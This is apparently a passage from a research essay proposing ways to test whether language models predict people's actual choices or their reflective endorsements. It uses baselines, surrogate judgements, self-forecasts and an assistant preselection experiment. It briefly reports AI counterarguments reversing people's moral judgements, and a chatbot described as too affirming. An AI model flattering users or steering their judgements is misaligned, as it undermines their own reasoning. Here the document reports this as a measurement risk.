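*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* shows how misleading raw agreement can be. People guessed whether someone close to them would accept various treatments for a stroke, and they were right 76.5% of the time. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they were right for 96% of 200 patients. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for everybody would have been right more often. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the guesses scored between −0.02 and 0.18 in the four scenarios.

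Language models often predict a person's answer to a question less accurately than a simple baseline, the average of other people's answers to that question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared this baseline with published model predictions from four data sets. The baseline was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Of the 52 papers reviewed that used simulated respondents, only six compared predictions with individuals' answers to several questions, and none of the six included this baseline.

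Ahn and colleagues also subtracted the average answer to each question and examined the remaining variation. In Twin-2K-500, the public data set for digital twins, about 61% of this variation was stable when people answered again, so a model could in principle predict it. The twins' predictions accounted for about 5%. Most of the stable variation was specific to one person's answer to one question, such as whether they like jazz or coriander. People's own earlier answers accounted for 58% of that part, while the model's predictions accounted for about 10%.

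A paired study could do the same subtraction for behaviour and for endorsement, then shuffle the predictions among participants to test whether the model was using anything specific to each person. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions for one data set, the share of variation explained fell from 4.44% to almost nothing, so the model had learned a little about individuals.

The same model without the file is another useful baseline. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.39 for a model given no information about the participants and 0.40 for one given their full interviews.

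Comparing a model's guesses with another person's helps show whether the question is hard or the model is weak. The fairest comparison is with a stranger who reads the same file as the model. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), models predicted health behaviour about as well as human raters did from similar short descriptions, and both fell short of data on what people had really done. A partner or friend also knows things that aren't in the file. Researchers have used guesses from people close to the person mostly in medicine, where *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. All 16 used hypothetical illnesses because researchers can't ask incapacitated patients what they want.

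A person's own forecast may be the hardest baseline for a model to beat. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that had asked members to predict their ratings of films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with later rating | Pairs of films put in the right order |
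|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 72% |
| Recommenders that the researchers trained | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |
| MovieLens's own recommender | 0.34 | 56% |

Adding the member's forecast to all the information available to the recommenders, which were not language models, reduced the error by 26%, so people knew something about their own taste that millions of ratings didn't contain. But on old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as members or better, and the difference between members and the trained recommenders in ordering films could be due to chance.

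A rating after watching a film is closer to endorsement than the decision to watch it, though a person can love a film and still regret staying up for it. People may be worse at predicting what they will do than what they would endorse, since they often fail to carry out their intentions. If so, the gap in their forecasts would be the reverse of the model's in the worked example, and an assistant could do best by predicting a person's behaviour and asking them what they would endorse.

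MovieLens also shows that such forecasts can be hard to collect. Members ignored 98.8% of the 3 million prompts, and only 551 of the 26,020 forecasts led to a usable rating. People tend to watch what they expect to like, so those 551 cases aren't typical. A paired study should pay all participants to answer about every choice.

### Cases where action and endorsement differ

If people endorsed 95% of what they did, a model that predicted behaviour perfectly could give the same answers when asked what people would endorse and be right 95% of the time, without having learned anything about reflection. Researchers could detect this only in the 5% of cases where people did not endorse what they did.

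When a person has two options and chooses one but endorses the other, any prediction must match either the choice or the endorsement. Researchers can therefore score each prediction against both. The table continues the worked example, assuming that action and endorsement differ in 250 of 1,000 cases.

| Question to the model | Matches what people did | Matches what people endorsed |
|---|---|---|
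| What did this person do? | 72% | 61% |
| What did this person endorse? | 70% | 63% |

The second row matters most because it shows that the model, when asked what people endorsed, more often named what they did. If it was right in 540 of the 750 cases where endorsement and behaviour agree, then it named the endorsed option in only 90 of the 250 where they differ, and the chosen option in the other 160. So in those cases it mostly predicted behaviour instead of endorsement. A model with a strong normative bias would make the opposite error, and its answers about behaviour would match the endorsement column better than the behaviour column.

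The mistake matters outside the laboratory because others may take a faithful imitation of someone as that person's endorsement, as *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) points out. A digital twin that has learned its owner's habit of agreeing to every meeting could accept invitations the owner would rather decline.

Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, propose a related check for simulated survey respondents, which compares the gap between what they say and do with the same gap in real people. They cite early evidence that belief and content sharing correlate almost perfectly in simulated respondents but only moderately in humans. In a paired study, a model might likewise understate the gap, for example by predicting that 3% of choices would go against the person's considered judgement when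 the real figure is 25%.

Some of the 25% would be noise, however. With the consistencies in the example, people who endorse everything they do would still appear to act against their own judgement in about 18% of cases, because each answer is sometimes a slip. Researchers can reduce this noise by keeping only the cases in which the person made the same choice twice and gave the same considered judgement twice. Slips would then produce apparent differences in only about 2.5% of cases. This would also discard roughly a third of the data, including answers from people who are truly torn, so researchers should report the full results as well.

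The cases also need to include both people who regret giving in to temptation and people who regret resisting it. If 200 of the 250 people gave in and wished they hadn't, a model could correctly predict what all 200 would endorse just by always naming the more virtuous option. The remaining 50 might include someone who took the larger, later payment out of habit and on reflection would rather have taken the smaller one and spent it on dinner with a friend that night. Reporting the model's score on those 50 separately would show whether it can predict when a person would endorse the less virtuous option.

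The number of cases in which people act against what they would endorse depends on which decisions are studied. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), participants weighed good evidence against less reliable social information. Those who scored higher on reflective reasoning were more likely to name a concrete way to check a claim, but they didn't choose differently from those who scored lower. The study compared different people rather than the same people before and after reflection, but it suggests that some decisions would produce few useful cases. Everyday temptations look more promising. Ahmed and colleagues cite research in which more than half of social media sessions conflicted with another important goal.

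### What could go wrong

*Socially desirable answers.* People may say they endorse giving the £5 to charity because it sounds good. Private questionnaires help a little. Making the answers binding helps more, for example by telling people that one of their considered judgements, picked at random, will decide what they receive next month. But a binding answer is partly behaviour, so temptation can affect it. Researchers could make the questions binding for half of the participants and compare the two groups' answers.

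People may also answer a different question from the one researchers meant to ask. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished content that draws engagement from content that belongs in an ideal feed. Their reasons were partly about what other people should see, so researchers studying personal endorsement have to ask people what they want for themselves.

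A study should test more than one reflection procedure, because the way people reflect can change what they conclude. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants read about a policy and then had no structured reflection, followed written instructions or talked to an AI that prompted them to reflect. A paired study could randomly assign people to the same three conditions. If the gap is 0.35 after one procedure and near zero after another, researchers should report both results instead of averaging them. The condition without structured reflection would also show how much of the endorsement score comes from predicting ordinary stated preferences.

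Answering one question can change the answer to the next. Kutzner and colleagues cite research in which people rated their satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it. The ratings correlated at 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when it came second. Similarly, reminding people of their choice right before asking what they endorse could encourage them to defend that choice. A study could therefore leave out the reminder for half of the participants.

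If the model being tested also guides people's reflection on what they endorse, it can make its own predictions come true. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), some participants reversed a moral judgement after reading a model's counterargument. In one dilemma, participants who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to reverse it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human afterwards, even if they hadn't chosen the AI the first time.

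The safest main condition therefore uses no AI during reflection. If a study does use one, it should be a different model from the one that makes the predictions. Either way, the researchers should store the predictions before anyone reflects and never show them to participants. Even a questionnaire can influence participants. One BITE user said the repeated surveys had drawn attention to the chatbot's habit of being too affirming.

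A person's own forecast could also affect the outcome, if people rate a film highly because they said they would like it. Chen and colleagues checked for this using forecasts that some MovieLens members gave for films they had rated years earlier and apparently forgotten. These forecasts couldn't have influenced the old ratings, but still had a correlation of 0.67 with them.

Dividing by consistency doesn't make two sets of questions equally hard. People may be more evenly split in their considered judgements than in their choices, as in the example where the gap changed sign, and this would make the judgements harder to predict. Researchers can calculate the gap using only decisions where the majority is about the same size for choices and judgements.

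A model may have been trained on accounts of a well-known experiment, so it could recall the result instead of predicting it. This had evidently happened with the models that recalled the result of the Shin-Kori poll. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a model on new choices and briefings, collected after its training and kept private until the test is over.

Researchers should test both a chatbot and its base model. Shapira and colleagues found that post-training worsens predictions in repeated games, so the two models may have very different gaps. A base model may not answer a direct question well, but it can continue a diary entry that begins "A week later, I looked back on that evening and". To keep the comparison fair, researchers should also give the post-trained model the diary format. They should always report the accuracies for behaviour and endorsement beside the gap,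 because post-training could shrink the gap just by making predictions of behaviour worse.

### Data that researchers could extend

Twin-2K-500 looks like the best starting point. It has a long file on each person, and Toubia and colleagues also measured how strongly each person prefers immediate rewards and how much they tend to give socially desirable answers. Three open-ended questions cover how people see themselves, including their ideals. But the data include no considered judgements of the choices, many of which had no real consequences. Peng and colleagues invited people back for their own studies, and researchers could do the same for steps 2 to 5. Newer models may have trained on the public answers, but those answers would serve only as the file, and the models would be tested on the new choices.

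MovieLens has members' real decisions and later ratings. Researchers would also have to ask members, perhaps a week after they watched a film, whether it was a good use of the evening, and find a way to include films that members decided not to watch.

PRISM, a public data set of chatbot conversations, covers 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in a reply and then rated 29,347 replies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that how well people's stated values match their ratings depends on how researchers measure each quality. People who valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, but not to replies that scored higher on simple measures of the text. A poor match may therefore only mean that the quality was measured badly. People also gave both their values and their ratings before they had used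 the advice. A follow-up in the style of BITE would collect their judgement after using it, if the participants could still be reached.

News data are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), 77% of 698 users listed the category they clicked most among their interests, but their stated interests and favourite categories otherwise overlapped little. A click on an unlisted category might reflect temptation, a passing event or an omission from the list, and only the reader could say which.

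The deliberative polls already measure participants' judgements before and after reflection, but not their behaviour. Researchers could add behaviour by recording an action, such as a donation to a campaign, before the event and asking participants afterwards whether they would make the same donation again.

### Letting each prediction act

An accurate prediction of what people would endorse is useful only if acting on it leaves them better off. Researchers could test this by comparing three versions of an assistant that are identical except in what they preselect. For example, when an episode ends at midnight, the first version preselects the option the viewer will probably choose, the second preselects the option the viewer would probably endorse, and the third preselects nothing and asks the viewer to choose. The viewer can change a preselected option with one tap.

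The first two versions behave identically when the two predictions agree, so only disagreements are informative. Similarly, Wojtowicz and colleagues mostly showed participants pairs of options on which two models differed. Researchers could assign the version at random each time the predictions disagree, then compare how much people regret the results. Random assignment would also make it easier to link regret to the assistant. Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group in their study of Claude conversations, so they could count regret only when users explicitly connected it to the AI's guidance, which excluded remarks such as "why do I keep doing this".

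The result could depend on when people are asked. According to research that Ahmed and colleagues cite, people regret what they did more in the short term, while regret about what they didn't do grows over the years. People might therefore rate an assistant that often steers them away from things well the next day but worse much later. Asking after a day and again after several months would detect some of this change. Initial preference is an even weaker measure. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of users preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted and 29% preferred the alternative, but this doesn't show which feed they would have been glad to have a month later.

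If the endorsement version does not reduce regret, the cause could be poor predictions, a reflection procedure that misses what people care about, or a preselected option that viewers ignore. The paired study helps distinguish these causes. If the model predicted the decisive cases well but people still had the same regrets, that would cast doubt on the procedure or the assistant rather than the predictions.

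Regret also depends on what people know about the option they didn't take. Uğurel and Yabe define it as the loss someone feels when their choice turns out worse than the alternative. When the alternative's outcome can be known, as with two payments or two televisions, researchers can reveal it before asking about regret. But they can't show a viewer who stopped at eleven how good the finale would have been that night, so the viewer has to imagine it.
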